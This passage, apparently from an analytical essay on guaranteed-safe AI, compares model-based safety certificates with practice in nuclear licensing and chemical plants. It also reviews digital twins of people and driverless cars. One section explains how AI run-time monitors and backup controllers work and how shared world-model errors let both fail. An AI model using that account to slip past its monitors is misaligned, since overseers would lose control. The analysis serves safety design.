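A blind test prevents people from adjusting a model to fit the answer. Choi, Baek and colleagues (2011) describe one in *OECD International Standard Problem ISP-50 on the ATLAS DVI Line Break Test*. In July 2009 a Korean research institute simulated a break in an emergency cooling line at its test facility. It gave the participants the exact test conditions but withheld the results until they had submitted their predictions. Thirteen organizations submitted 17 calculations. The institute then released measurements of 269 variables, along with temperatures at 264 points in the core, and the participants tried again. Comparing the two rounds can separate what a team could predict from what it could explain after seeing the measurements.

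A blind test needs a new experiment, and for many accidents that is expensive or dangerous. An international exercise on ammonia clouds, run between 2021 and 2024, relied on field trials from the 1980s and 1990s. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* reports that 21 independent teams supplied 27 sets of results. According to ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* page, the exercise also helped in planning new large-scale releases in the United States, which could provide fresh data.

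Independent teams are useful only if their errors are independent. In the styrene problem, a majority vote would have chosen the critical temperature that was probably wrong, because two of the three simulators and the published tables used it.

Another remedy is to state where a model is valid and require extra work from anyone who goes beyond that range. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency sets out such a process for system codes. The user lists and ranks the physical effects that matter in the accident, then checks the code's equation for each important effect against experiments and the whole code against tests on scaled-down reactors. Finally, the user must show that the results still apply at full size. This process might have exposed the missing boiling in the Three Mile Island simulator, provided that someone had listed boiling as one of the effects.

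The agency also recommends better training and checks by an independent expert. *The 'Code-User Effect' and the International Training Program* (D'Auria, 2007) describes a course that certified only participants who solved their assigned problems. The agency says that training and software for checking inputs and outputs have proved effective, but it gives no figures, and BEMUSE still found large user effects more than a decade later.

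The clearest measured success came from the ammonia project, where shared assumptions cut the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of six. This shows that the teams agreed more closely, but not that their estimates were closer to the truth. The estimates would have agreed just as well if the organizers had told every team to use the same wrong pipe length.

### Would a certificate reduce misplaced trust?

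A formal certificate would remove some of these errors. A checked proof could not contain a numerical mistake like the one in Silverstein's exam question. The modellers would also have to specify what the ammonia teams left open. They would need one exact definition of "catastrophic rupture", and they would have to state the length of the pipe, which anyone could then check against a drawing. The coordinators of the ammonia project had to extract such assumptions from the teams' reports before they could explain the disagreement.

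Writing an assumption down helps less when the reader cannot tell that it is wrong. A certificate for the styrene columns would list a critical temperature of 647 K, and an auditor who looked it up would probably approve it. A certificate for the heat exchanger would list zero sealing strips, which would mean something only to someone who knew the exchanger. A certificate for Sloley's heater might not mention the weight of the liquid above it at all, because the model omitted its effect.

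Ammann recognizes this problem in ARIA's 2026 programme thesis. As AI systems find and check more of the proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit carefully. Ammann wants tools that point out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can check the work of a much larger group of AI agents. These are aims of the programme, not results. Ammann also notes that a proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it.

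Finding every wrong assumption in a world model could be hard. Suppose a model contains 20 wrong assumptions that matter, and an auditor has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A second auditor whose mistakes are independent of the first's raises it to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If both auditors rely on the same published tables, the second adds much less. The RTO model at the Brazilian refinery had about 100,000 equations, so even reading the assumptions of a large plant model would take a long time.

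People who never read a certificate's assumptions may trust it more than they would trust a simulation. Silverstein's students deferred to a simulator because it seemed smarter than they were, and the word "proved" could easily have a stronger effect. The nearest precedent for such a certificate is the uncertainty bands in BEMUSE. Most came with a precise statistical statement, 95% confidence about the 95th percentile, but a reader who saw only one band would not have known how different the other 13 were.

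A certificate is therefore likely to make trust better founded among the few people who audit it, but may make it less well founded among everyone else. Developers could reduce that risk by testing world models the way the nuclear agency tests system codes. Several teams would separately model the same system, state their assumptions and predict an experiment's result before seeing it. Anyone asked to rely on the certificate would then see how far the teams disagreed.

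Such exercises are slow. The ammonia project took three years, most of it before AI could do much of the work. AI agents could now quickly produce dozens of models of one plant. But agents built on the same AI model might all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

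## Where has model-based assurance of plants worked, and what supported it?

Despite these weaknesses, engineers rely on plant models for some decisions that directly affect safety, often with good results. They test control software on a simulated plant before connecting it to the real one, and regulators license nuclear reactors based partly on calculations of how accidents would unfold. In both cases, the decision also depends on something other than the model.

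### Testing control software before start-up

Suppliers test a plant's control system at the factory before shipping it. They often tie each command back to its own confirmation, so a command to start a pump returns as a signal that the pump is running. Packt's *Examples of best use*, from a guide to training simulators, warns that control systems still contain many bugs after such tests, partly because some control strategies need a dynamic test.

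Suppose a programmer has reversed the pressure controller on the benzene column, so that it cuts the cooling water when the pressure rises. The tied-back test passes, because the valve moves when the controller signals it to. On a dynamic simulator, the pressure rises, the controller closes the valve further, and the pressure rises faster. The mistake is obvious within minutes, even if the model has the wrong tray efficiency.

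*Virtual Commissioning of a Large LNG Plant* (Krause, 2007) describes a large test of this kind at Snøhvit, a plant in northern Norway that liquefies natural gas. A dynamic model calculated the behaviour of the wells, the pipelines to shore and the gas plant. One emulator ran the control computers' original code with the same configuration files, and another replaced the safety system. The operators' screens were the same product as in the real control room. The control computers had more than 10,000 connections to the process and 94,000 function blocks, the small units that make up control programs. Their emulator updated its values twice a second.

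The testers first checked that each valve moved in the right direction, then turned to harder questions, such as whether the compressors' protection against surge (a damaging reversal of flow) would work. They also ran through the suppliers' start-up and operating procedures, because several of the processes were new. They found and resolved more than 500 items during these checks. Krause, who developed the emulator, doesn't define an item, so some were probably trivial. The emulator left out network delays, so the testers could have missed some timing faults.

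The real start-up went badly for a different reason. The operator, StatoilHydro (now Equinor), had planned for start-up to take six to ten months, but Equinor (2008) reported that leaks in the cooling system and their repair had disrupted it. According to Petroleum News' *Melkoya restarts after two-month break* (2008), several seawater heat exchangers were not robust enough, and the plant restarted that July at about 60% of capacity. Oil & Gas Journal's *StatoilHydro shutting down Hammerfest LNG for 3 months* reports that the plant later reached about full capacity but still needed major work to make it more robust. The company replaced 15 heat exchangers in 2009 (Equinor, 2009). A process simulator calculates how much heat an exchanger transfers but does not predict how long its metal will last. The July 2008 restart took less than nine hours, a record, which is consistent with good controls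 and procedures but does not show that the simulator was responsible for it.

Engineers at Loviisa, a Finnish nuclear plant, had the advantage of a working plant to compare their tests with. Between 2014 and 2019 the plant's owner, Fortum, replaced some of its most important controls with digital ones from Rolls-Royce. *Experiences Utilizing Apros® Simulator in a renewal with Digital I&C* (Heikkilä, 2019) describes the tests. Engineers first connected a model of the plant to emulated versions of the new systems. They then substituted the real control cabinets one at a time and compared the results with the earlier runs, which helped them trace any difference to its source. For the reactor power controller, operators and control engineers chose 13 test cases and compared its behaviour with a model of the old controller. The Finnish regulator asked for additional tests, and some of the regulatory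 tests went beyond the accidents the plant was designed for.

According to Fortum (2024), simulation had already revealed many problems in the logic and interfaces during basic design, and the supplier corrected them before the next design phase. Heikkilä estimates that the simulator saved about seven months of testing with the real cabinets, and reports no significant deficiencies during or after commissioning. Fortum helped to develop the simulator, so it has an interest in reporting success, but it also had to run the reactors afterwards. Engineers could check the power controller on the real plant in only a limited range of disturbances, so the clean record is weaker evidence about emergencies, although Fortum had included selected accidents in the simulated tests.

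Many of the faults are logic errors that an engineer can confirm once the simulator has exposed them. In Packt's *Examples of OTS issue findings*, engineers simulated a fire, and the control system triggered a blowdown, which would have released flammable gas through the flare with a fire nearby. The system should have kept the gas in the pipes. Control Global reports that engineers at the New York utility Con Edison found problems with raw water control and a missing means of recirculation. Geir Fillip Håseth of Norske Shell, quoted in ABB's *System 800xA Simulator*, says the Ormen Lange gas plant consistently caught logic errors before they reached the control system. In ABB's *Process control commissioning at Ormen Lange* (2011), his colleague Arne Røsdal says "there is a limit to how much you can do in a simulator". The plant brought in experts to tune its controls during start-up.

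The largest count of issues found comes from DNV, a Norwegian company that tests ships and offshore equipment. It connects the real control computer to a simulated vessel, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. *Hardware-in-the-loop testing of marine control systems* (Skjetne and Egeland, 2006) proposed the method as a way to certify such systems. DNV's *HIL Testing for Offshore Systems* reports more than 14,000 issues in more than 500 control systems, or about 28 per system. DNV sells the service, and its total doesn't show how many of the issues were dangerous or how many the tests missed. A DNV employee's review, *How effective are software testing methods on MOUs?* (Card, 2014), drew on experience in other industries. It rated code inspection, in which people read the program, as potentially more effective than the other methods.

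Checking control system upgrades on a simulator is common in Norway's oil and gas industry, at least among companies that already own simulators. *Survey on simulator training in Norwegian oil & gas industry* (Komulainen and Sannerud, 2014) received 99 answers from about 250 simulator users. Of the 91 who answered a question about uses other than training, 68 said their plant checked control system upgrades on the simulator. On average, respondents thought a simulator saved 18 days when starting up a new platform, but the survey did not compare start-ups with and without one.

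These tests can succeed with a much rougher model than a safety proof would need, because the model only has to trigger the fault. A controller that closes a valve it should open is wrong whatever the distillation column's tray efficiency, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the program. If the model is wrong, the test may miss a fault, but commissioning engineers or the plant's safeguards may still catch it.

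### Formal proof of control logic

Finnish nuclear plants also use formal proof, for the control logic rather than the physics. In model checking, software examines every state that a model of the logic can reach. It either confirms that a stated property always holds or produces a sequence of events that violates it. *Model Checking for Licensing Support in the Finnish Nuclear Industry* (Pakonen, Valkonen and colleagues, 2014) describes how the research centre VTT used model checking to review the new controls at Loviisa. *Practical applications of model checking* reports that VTT has done such work for three Finnish plants since 2008, hired by either the regulator or the owners. The design errors VTT finds often depend on circumstances that are otherwise hard to take into account, such as the exact timing of events.

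Suppose an analyst wants to prove that, after a high-pressure signal, the trip command stays on until an operator resets it. The analyst can let every input signal take any value at any moment. This over-approximates every possible plant, so the proof needs no model of the column. If the check fails, the sequence that violates the property may be physically impossible, such as a pressure that doubles and halves within a tenth of a second, and an engineer has to judge whether it matters. A successful proof would not show that the pressure gauge is right or that the trip is enough to protect the column.

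Formal proof has worked for other critical software too. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann adds that the effort these proofs require has historically grown too fast as systems get larger, a problem that ARIA hopes AI can solve.

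### How regulators accept a loss-of-coolant calculation

Nuclear licensing is the closest precedent for certifying safety against a model of the physical world, because nobody can test a severe accident on the plant itself. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe in the cooling circuit breaks and much of the water around the fuel turns to steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay still produces about 6% of full power just after shutdown and more than 1% an hour later. Emergency systems must return water to the fuel before the cladding, the zirconium alloy tubes around it, overheats. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which makes the cladding brittle and releases hydrogen and more heat.

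The US rule of 1974 defined acceptable results much as a safety specification would. The calculated cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness, and the hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the plant must be able to cool it for as long as necessary.

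A calculation with a modern, realistic model gains acceptance roughly like this:

1. Define the accident. Analysts specify the break and the state of the plant. They also assume the most damaging single failure in the emergency equipment, such as a diesel generator that does not start.
2. Rank the phenomena. Experts rank the physical effects in each phase of the accident, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also recommends.
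3. Freeze the code. The developers fix one version, so that all the evidence concerns the same program.
4. Compare it with experiments, both on single effects, such as heat transfer from a hot rod to steam, and on scaled-down reactors. Analysts represent the experiments and the plant in similar ways, which helps to limit the user effects found in the international exercises.
5. Estimate the uncertainties. The differences between code and experiment give a range for each important effect, with an allowance for the change of scale. Plant data give ranges for quantities such as reactor power.
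6. Combine them. Analysts often run the code many times with randomly drawn inputs, as most of the BEMUSE teams did. In the United States they normally look for a value that has at least a 95% probability of covering the true one.
7. Compare the result with the limit. The regulator reviews the evidence behind the calculation as well as the final temperature.

US owners must then track changes and errors in the accepted model. They estimate how each one affects the calculated temperature and report at least once a year. If the effects add up to more than 50 °F (28 °C), they have 30 days to report. Effects in opposite directions do not cancel, so +30 °F and −30 °F count as 60 °F. A similar rule could help decide when a changing digital twin needs a new certificate.

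### Pessimistic models and realistic ones

US plants at first had to use deliberately pessimistic models. Appendix K of the licensing regulations required analysts to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, that decay heat was 20% above a 1971 standard, and that emergency water injected during an early phase of a large pipe break was lost. In 1988 the regulator also began to accept best-estimate models, which aim for the most accurate prediction, provided that analysts account for their uncertainty.

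An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the best estimate of the peak cladding temperature is 900 °C, and three uncertainties affect it, each with a normal distribution:

| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation | Increase at its 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Decay heat | 40 °C | 66 °C |
| Heat stored in the fuel | 60 °C | 99 °C |
| Cooling as the water returns | 80 °C | 132 °C |

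A pessimistic analyst who puts all three at their 95th percentile at once gets 1,196 °C, just 8 °C below the limit. If the uncertainties are independent and their effects add, the combined standard deviation is

√(40² + 60² + 80²) ≈ 108 °C

and the 95th percentile of the total is 900 + 1.645 × 108 ≈ 1,077 °C. That leaves 127 °C, which the owner could use to run the reactor at higher power. But the calculation depends on independence. If one mistaken equation pushes all three quantities in the same direction, the 95th percentile can be as high as the pessimistic figure.

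The pessimistic method also leaves a margin for effects that nobody has listed. An owner who raises the power until the realistic 95th percentile reaches 1,204 °C has used up that margin, whereas a plant held to the pessimistic calculation keeps about 119 °C. However, whether an assumption is pessimistic depends on what is being checked. In the earlier tank example, assuming a high inflow is cautious when checking for overflow but optimistic when checking whether the tank will run dry.

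### The experiments behind the codes

Governments built large experiments to support these calculations. In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling in Semiscale, a small, electrically heated rig, and found that steam could carry the emergency water out through the break before it reached the core. This finding led to the rule that analysts must treat that water as lost. From 1978 to 1985, researchers deliberately subjected LOFT, a 50 MW reactor also in Idaho, to loss-of-coolant accidents with nuclear fuel in its core. LOFT had about 1/65 of the power of a unit at Zion, the plant in the BEMUSE exercise.

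Germany, Japan and the United States then shared a programme of larger tests. One Japanese facility had about 2,000 full-length imitation fuel rods, most electrically heated. At Mannheim in Germany, researchers used a full-size reactor vessel and injected steam and water in place of a core. They found that emergency water reached the bottom of the vessel more easily than tests in small rigs had suggested. In a wide vessel, steam can rise on one side while water runs down on the other. The small-rig results were on the safe side, but nobody could have been sure of that without the full-size test.

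No commercial reactor has had a large pipe break of this kind, so the final prediction for a whole plant remains untested. The process also depends heavily on step 1. Better equations for cladding temperature would not have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island or Fukushima. In the 1970s analysts concentrated on large breaks, but the water at Three Mile Island escaped through a small valve. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled all but one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators, a far worse failure than one generator failing to start.

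Even so, licensing shows that people can build a strong, reviewable case for a model of an accident they cannot stage. They could do so because they had a limited list of important phenomena, decades of experiments, and margins large enough to cover disagreements like those in the BEMUSE exercise.

### Why plants also have relief valves

Chemical plants seldom have this much experimental evidence, so their margins are harder to judge. *Dynamic simulation of an LNG plant fuel gas system* (Ha, Beattie and Mohammed, 2025) describes a simulated pressure surge in the fuel supply of a gas plant. With the final control scheme, the pressure peaked at 996 psi, 4 psi below the set point of a trip (PTQ, *Gas 2025 Issue*, 2025). The engineers considered this margin comfortable because a pressure transmitter is typically accurate to 0.1%, or about 1 psi. But that figure doesn't include error in the model,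 and if the model underestimates the peak by 0.5%, the real pressure would pass the set point. The likely result is lost production, because the trip would shut down the equipment, and this protection makes a thin margin in the model much more tolerable.

A relief valve needs a much simpler model than a control system does. If the benzene column loses all its cooling water, vapour can no longer condense, and the valve must let it out as fast as the reboiler produces it. At 3.0 MW, and with about 380 kJ needed to evaporate each kilogram, the flow is

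3,000 / 380 ≈ 7.9 kg per second

The engineer doesn't need to know the tray efficiency or why the cooling failed, but does need to know the heat input. After a cleaning, the reboiler could deliver 4.8 MW if operators left the steam at its old temperature, and the valve would then have to pass 12.6 kg per second. A careful designer therefore uses the highest heat input the equipment can physically deliver.

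*Deviation propagation analysis along a cumene process by using dynamic simulations* (Murillo, Berdouzi and colleagues, 2018) designs the relief valves of three simulated columns for a total loss of condenser cooling, because this causes the largest pressure rise at the top of a column. It then simulates smaller disturbances, such as a partial loss of coolant, to find how a disturbance in one column spreads to the others and which further safeguards the plant needs.

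Jimoh and Wozny, in *Simulation and Experimental Analysis of Operational Failures*, tested a similar model against a real column that separated methanol from water. The column was 10 cm wide and had 22 trays. They cut the cooling water from 160 to 20 litres an hour, and the pressure rose from 1.10 to 1.37 bar. They then opened the relief valve by hand because the cooling water had reached its temperature limit. The model matched the pressure rise well. It matched the relief phase less well, possibly because the coefficient for flow through the valve was inaccurate.

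Photographs from the pilot column showed the froth on the trays swelling within about a second, and a mixture of liquid and vapour left through the valve. A designer who expects only vapour may therefore choose too small a valve. The researchers had also simulated a case that reached 6 bar, far above the experimental pressure. Even relief valves, which are simpler to analyse than whole plants, need testing.

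### What several protection layers achieve together

Plants combine several protection layers, and engineers often estimate their joint effect by multiplication. Suppose the benzene column loses its cooling water once in ten years:

| Event | Chance | Frequency so far (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water fails | – | 0.1 |
| Operator does not act on the pressure alarm | 1 in 10 | 0.01 |
| Automatic trip does not shut off the steam | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
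| Relief valve does not open | 1 in 100 | 0.000001 |

The column bursts about once in a million years on this estimate, although no single layer is more than 99% reliable. A simulator would have to be very good to support that figure by itself. With layers, the owner can support each layer's reliability figure with tests of alarms, trips and valves, which are cheaper and more plentiful than tests of whole plants.

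But the multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm, the trip and the relief valve all connect to the column through one short pipe, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that dirt has blocked it. A blockage disables all three, so the frequency is at least

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years, a hundred times the first estimate. The individual failure rates in the table can still be exactly right, because the blockage accounts for only a small part of each. Tests that record the layers separately would not reveal the problem. Plugging is a realistic cause, as Kister's survey of towers showed.

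Neglect, like a blocked pipe, can impair more than one safeguard at once, as at Texas City, where several indications of the tower's level were faulty at the same time. Designers therefore give a trip its own sensor and valve, separate from the control system's, and make the valve close if it loses power. They can also add a second relief valve on a different pipe. These precautions remove particular shared causes of failure, but poor maintenance can still affect every layer.

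A simulator can also introduce the same error into several safeguards. If engineers use one faulty property database to tune the controls, choose the trip setting and size the relief valve, all three safeguards share the mistake.

### Monitors and backup controllers for AI

Guaranteed safe AI borrows part of this arrangement. For physical systems, Ammann envisages a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the three working together. In the simplex design from the earlier discussion of monitoring, the rule for accepting an action can be written as

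R(x, u) ⊆ B

Here R(x, u) is the set of states the model allows after action u in state x, and B is the set of states from which the backup controller can still bring the system to safety. If any state in R(x, u) is outside B, the monitor rejects the action and the backup controller takes over.

Both R and B usually come from the world model, so they can share its errors. Suppose the pressure in the column must stay below 2.0 bar. According to the model, the pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar per minute after a loss of cooling, and the backup needs three minutes to detect the loss and shut off the steam. The monitor therefore lets the main controller run the column at up to 1.7 bar. If the true rate is 0.2 bar per minute, the pressure can reach 2.3 bar before the backup finishes. The same model error then causes both the proof and the backup to fail, but a relief valve set at 2.0 bar still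 opens.

Shared errors like this can greatly weaken the guarantee for a monitored system. In the earlier example, a monitor and backup that caught 99% of model errors raised the one-year guarantee to about 0.995. If the monitor shares one in ten of those errors, the monitor and backup catch only about 89%, and the guarantee drops to about 0.94. Developers could reduce the number of shared errors by giving the monitor separate sensors and a model from a different team, as plants do with trips.

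| Support | In plants and nuclear licensing | In the AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the model | Experiments at several scales, operating data | Expert audit, comparison with data; no comparable experimental programme yet |
| Detection of trouble | Alarms and trips with their own sensors | Run-time monitor, often based on the same world model |
| Response | Trip shuts off heat or feed | Backup controller |
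| Safe state | Usually known, such as a cooled reactor or an unheated column | Depends on the application |
| Safeguard that works without the model | Relief valve, overflow pipe | Physical limits or lists of permitted actions, where designers can add them |

### What ARIA's application teams have shown

ARIA's application projects were meant to test these ideas. In its original call, ARIA sought teams that would use its gatekeeper AI to build products for areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. When the agency changed course, the teams lost the tool their products were supposed to use, though ARIA was considering extensions for a few first-phase teams that had made exceptional progress.

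ARIA's programme page gives the most detail on SAILS, a project on the supply of medicines led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply processes, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products. The interviews may help the team find important failures, much as ranking phenomena does in nuclear licensing. However, ARIA reports no certified controller from the project and no measurements of how well the models predict real deliveries. It also lists electricity grid balancing as a possible demonstration, but gives no results.

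A safe state is harder to find in these applications than in a distillation column, where an operator can shut off the steam and wait. A grid operator who disconnects customers protects the equipment but causes a blackout, and a medicine supplier that stops shipping harms patients once stocks run out.

Stocks could still leave time for a backup to act, as the free height does in the tank. Suppose a warehouse holds 30 days' supply of a medicine, and an error makes the AI system stop ordering more. If the monitor detects the error after 7 days and a human planner's replacement order takes 14 days to arrive, the warehouse will still have 9 days' supply when it does. If the error arose from a shortage that affects every supplier, the replacement may take 60 days, and the warehouse will be empty for more than a month.

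## Why is a physical plant an easier case than an open-ended environment?

A medicine supply chain is harder to model than a distillation column, largely because it depends on people's decisions. An AI system that works through people, markets or the internet operates in an even more open-ended environment, because nobody can list in advance all the states, actors and actions that matter. Engineers rely on several properties of plants that such environments mostly lack, although software can be easier to model than a plant.

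### What makes a plant easier to model

Suppose the company that owns the benzene column puts one AI system in charge of the column and another in charge of selling the benzene. The sales system writes to customers, sets prices, signs contracts and arranges deliveries.

The column's model starts from conservation laws. Mass and energy balances hold in every operating regime, including untested ones, so engineers can calculate limits on what an unfamiliar event could do. For example, a tank cannot fill faster than liquid flows in, whatever goes wrong with its outlet. The sales system has balances too, since benzene and money must both come from somewhere. But demand and trust are not conserved, and a rumour can halve a price overnight. The modeller has to use statistical patterns, such as customers buying less when the price rises, and these may fail outside the conditions in which the data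 were collected.

A plant also has a fixed boundary. Drawings show the pipes and cables that cross it, so engineers have a finite list of places to check for problems. A message has no such boundary, because its recipient can forward it to anyone. Account permissions can restrict whom the sales system contacts and how much it spends, but they can't restrict what its customers do next.

Engineers know the equipment inside a plant's boundary. Pumps, valves and trays come with specifications, and similar ones have run elsewhere for decades, so Kister could collect 900 cases of tower trouble. An open-ended environment can include customers, and the best substitute for a customer's specifications is their past behaviour. Past behaviour may be a poor guide to a competitor's AI system, because its developer can replace it with a different version at any time.

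Instruments measure most of a plant's important variables. A gauge can be badly wrong, as at Texas City, but a technician can check it against a standard. No instrument measures the highest price a customer would pay, and the customer has good reason to hide it. The sales system has to rely on what people write, buy and say in surveys, all of which they can change if it suits them.

The column's controller has only 10,000 possible actions if reflux and heating each have 100 settings. A 20-word message from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible versions, though most are gibberish. A barrier certificate can cover infinitely many feed compositions, so the number of messages alone would not rule out a proof. But the certificate works partly because similar compositions make the column behave similarly, whereas adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a message. The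 company could restrict the sales system to approved templates, but that would make it less useful.

A plant changes slowly, which gives a monitor time to work. If the column takes two hours to settle after a change, a monitor that reads the instruments every minute gets about 120 readings in that time. A system that sends ten messages a second would send 600 between readings. A cap on messages per hour would help with that, but not with effects that are slower than anything in a plant, such as customers who feel cheated and leave a year later, when it is hard to tell why.

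Engineers can bring the column back to nearly the same state and repeat a test, but a customer remembers the first negotiation, so the second one is a different test. Companies avoid this problem by running randomized trials, which treat two similar groups differently and compare the average results. Such trials need many people, can mislead if the groups influence each other, and may miss a rare but serious outcome.

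Finally, an operator can usually shut the column down safely. Switching off the sales system stops new messages but leaves its existing contracts in force, so the company would need contracts it can cancel.

A company can build some of these properties into an AI deployment by limiting permissions, actions and speed. But it cannot make demand obey a conservation law or read people's intentions from a gauge. To account for demand and intentions, it needs a model of people, and researchers have recently measured how good such models are.

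### How well models predict people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins" of individual people in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They made each twin by giving a language model one person's answers to more than 500 questions about background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and asked the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article.

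The researchers used two main measures, accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. Correlation measures how well the twins reproduce the differences between people, where 0 means the twins' answers don't indicate who answers higher.

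| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over a model given no information about the person. They improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

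The twins' answers also varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, which is a worse problem for a safety proof. The model allows too little variation to be an over-approximation. If reactions followed a normal distribution and the model's standard deviation were 30% too small, a reaction predicted for one person in 740 would come from one in 56. The twins were also more rational, better informed, and more accepting of technology such as hiring algorithms than the people they represented. A safety check against such twins would therefore include too few careless or suspicious people.

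Peng and colleagues also tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation in any version was 0.23. Those models are now well behind the best available, and later work shows that newer models and richer data help with some questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and surveyed them. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate these people. Given both the interviews and the surveys, the simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Always picking the most common answer would match 59.3%, and the people themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers two weeks later. The simulations therefore closed about two-thirds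 of the gap between those two figures.

That is a strong result for opinions, but in economic games with real money, the interviews and surveys did not make the predictions more accurate. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. A customer deciding whether to buy benzene is probably more like a player in those games than a person answering a survey.

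The 79.5% figure means that about one answer in five changed within two weeks without any AI system trying to change it. By contrast, an engineer who reads a working thermometer twice in a steady column expects nearly the same number.

A model can also get the average right while barely predicting how individuals respond. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 experiments with twins that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. In one, on how the framing of a question affects choices, the effects were fairly close, at 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in the twins. But among people who saw the same version of the question, the correlation with their twins was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The averages were not reliable either. In an experiment on sunk costs, the effect was −0.62 in people and +0.91 in the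 twins.

Wang and colleagues then chose an easier test, in which a person's political party was directly relevant to the answers. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4 roughly halved the error in the averages but raised the mean correlation only from 0.19 to 0.22. More personal data may not improve the correlation. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis by Florès in which a few facts from a profile predicted the twins' answers better than the real people's answers.

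Training a model specifically on human behaviour looks more promising. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental results. Its accuracy in predicting individuals averaged 50.4% across 29 kinds of behaviour, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for general-purpose frontier models. In experiments held out of its training, its predictions of effect size were off by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, while the other models' errors were all above 1.2. Much of the weakness of current twins may therefore come from how developers train general-purpose models, and different training could reduce it. Still, 0.22 is about the size of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect, so Chiron could easily miss a small effect or predict one that does not exist.

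### Driverless cars

A driverless car falls between a plant and an open-ended environment. Engineers understand its mechanics well, and it can only steer, accelerate and brake. It can usually stop, but it shares the road with people nobody controls.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and tests its software heavily in simulation. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February and billions more in virtual worlds. Its latest simulator is a neural network that generates camera images and lidar data (distances measured with lasers). Engineers use it to create events too rare to collect on the road, such as encounters with a tornado or an elephant. They also replay recorded drives with a different decision, for instance to see whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead.

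This simulator, a trained black box, would be at Level 1 on the scale of world models. Waymo uses it to prepare and test its driving software but does not claim a proof. *Towards Safe World Models* explains that the value of such tests as evidence depends on whether the simulator is independent enough of the system it evaluates and whether it covers the conditions of real use. The survey also warns that realistic images can conceal wrong physics.

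Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. No plant could supply that much evidence, because Waymo's cars repeat similar tasks all day, while a refinery tower may start up only a few times a year. Even so, by the 3/n rule for clean records, a type of accident that had never happened in 270 million miles could still happen as often as about once every 90 million miles.

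The same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes a separate incident in which a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. These entries had continued despite corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo, which says no collisions or injuries resulted, stopped freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides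 in five areas.

The crash record and the ban are compatible, because cars that are safer than human drivers on average can still be dangerous in a particular condition. Suppose one mile in 1,000 passes a construction closure, and the cars are ten times as dangerous there as an average human driver. The overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 81% instead of 82%.

The news reports do not explain why the cars entered the closure. The simulator may have lacked such closures or modelled them badly, or it may have revealed the problem and the fix may have failed. In both incidents, the car had to recognize what other people had decided about the use of the road, which the laws of motion do not determine. The regulator removed the conditions in which the evidence was weak, a remedy that a plant engineer would recognize. That is harder for an AI system on the internet, where nobody has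 a list of the conditions to exclude.

### When the environment responds to the AI

The flow through a valve depends on the valve's position, whichever controller chose it. Engineers can therefore fit a model while one controller runs the column and use the model to check another. People, however, may respond to the AI system itself, or to the news that somebody has certified it. The condition for an over-approximation becomes

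F(x; π, c) ⊆ F̂(x)

where π is the AI system's policy and c is the certificate. The developers need this to hold after deployment, but their data come from a time when neither π nor c existed.

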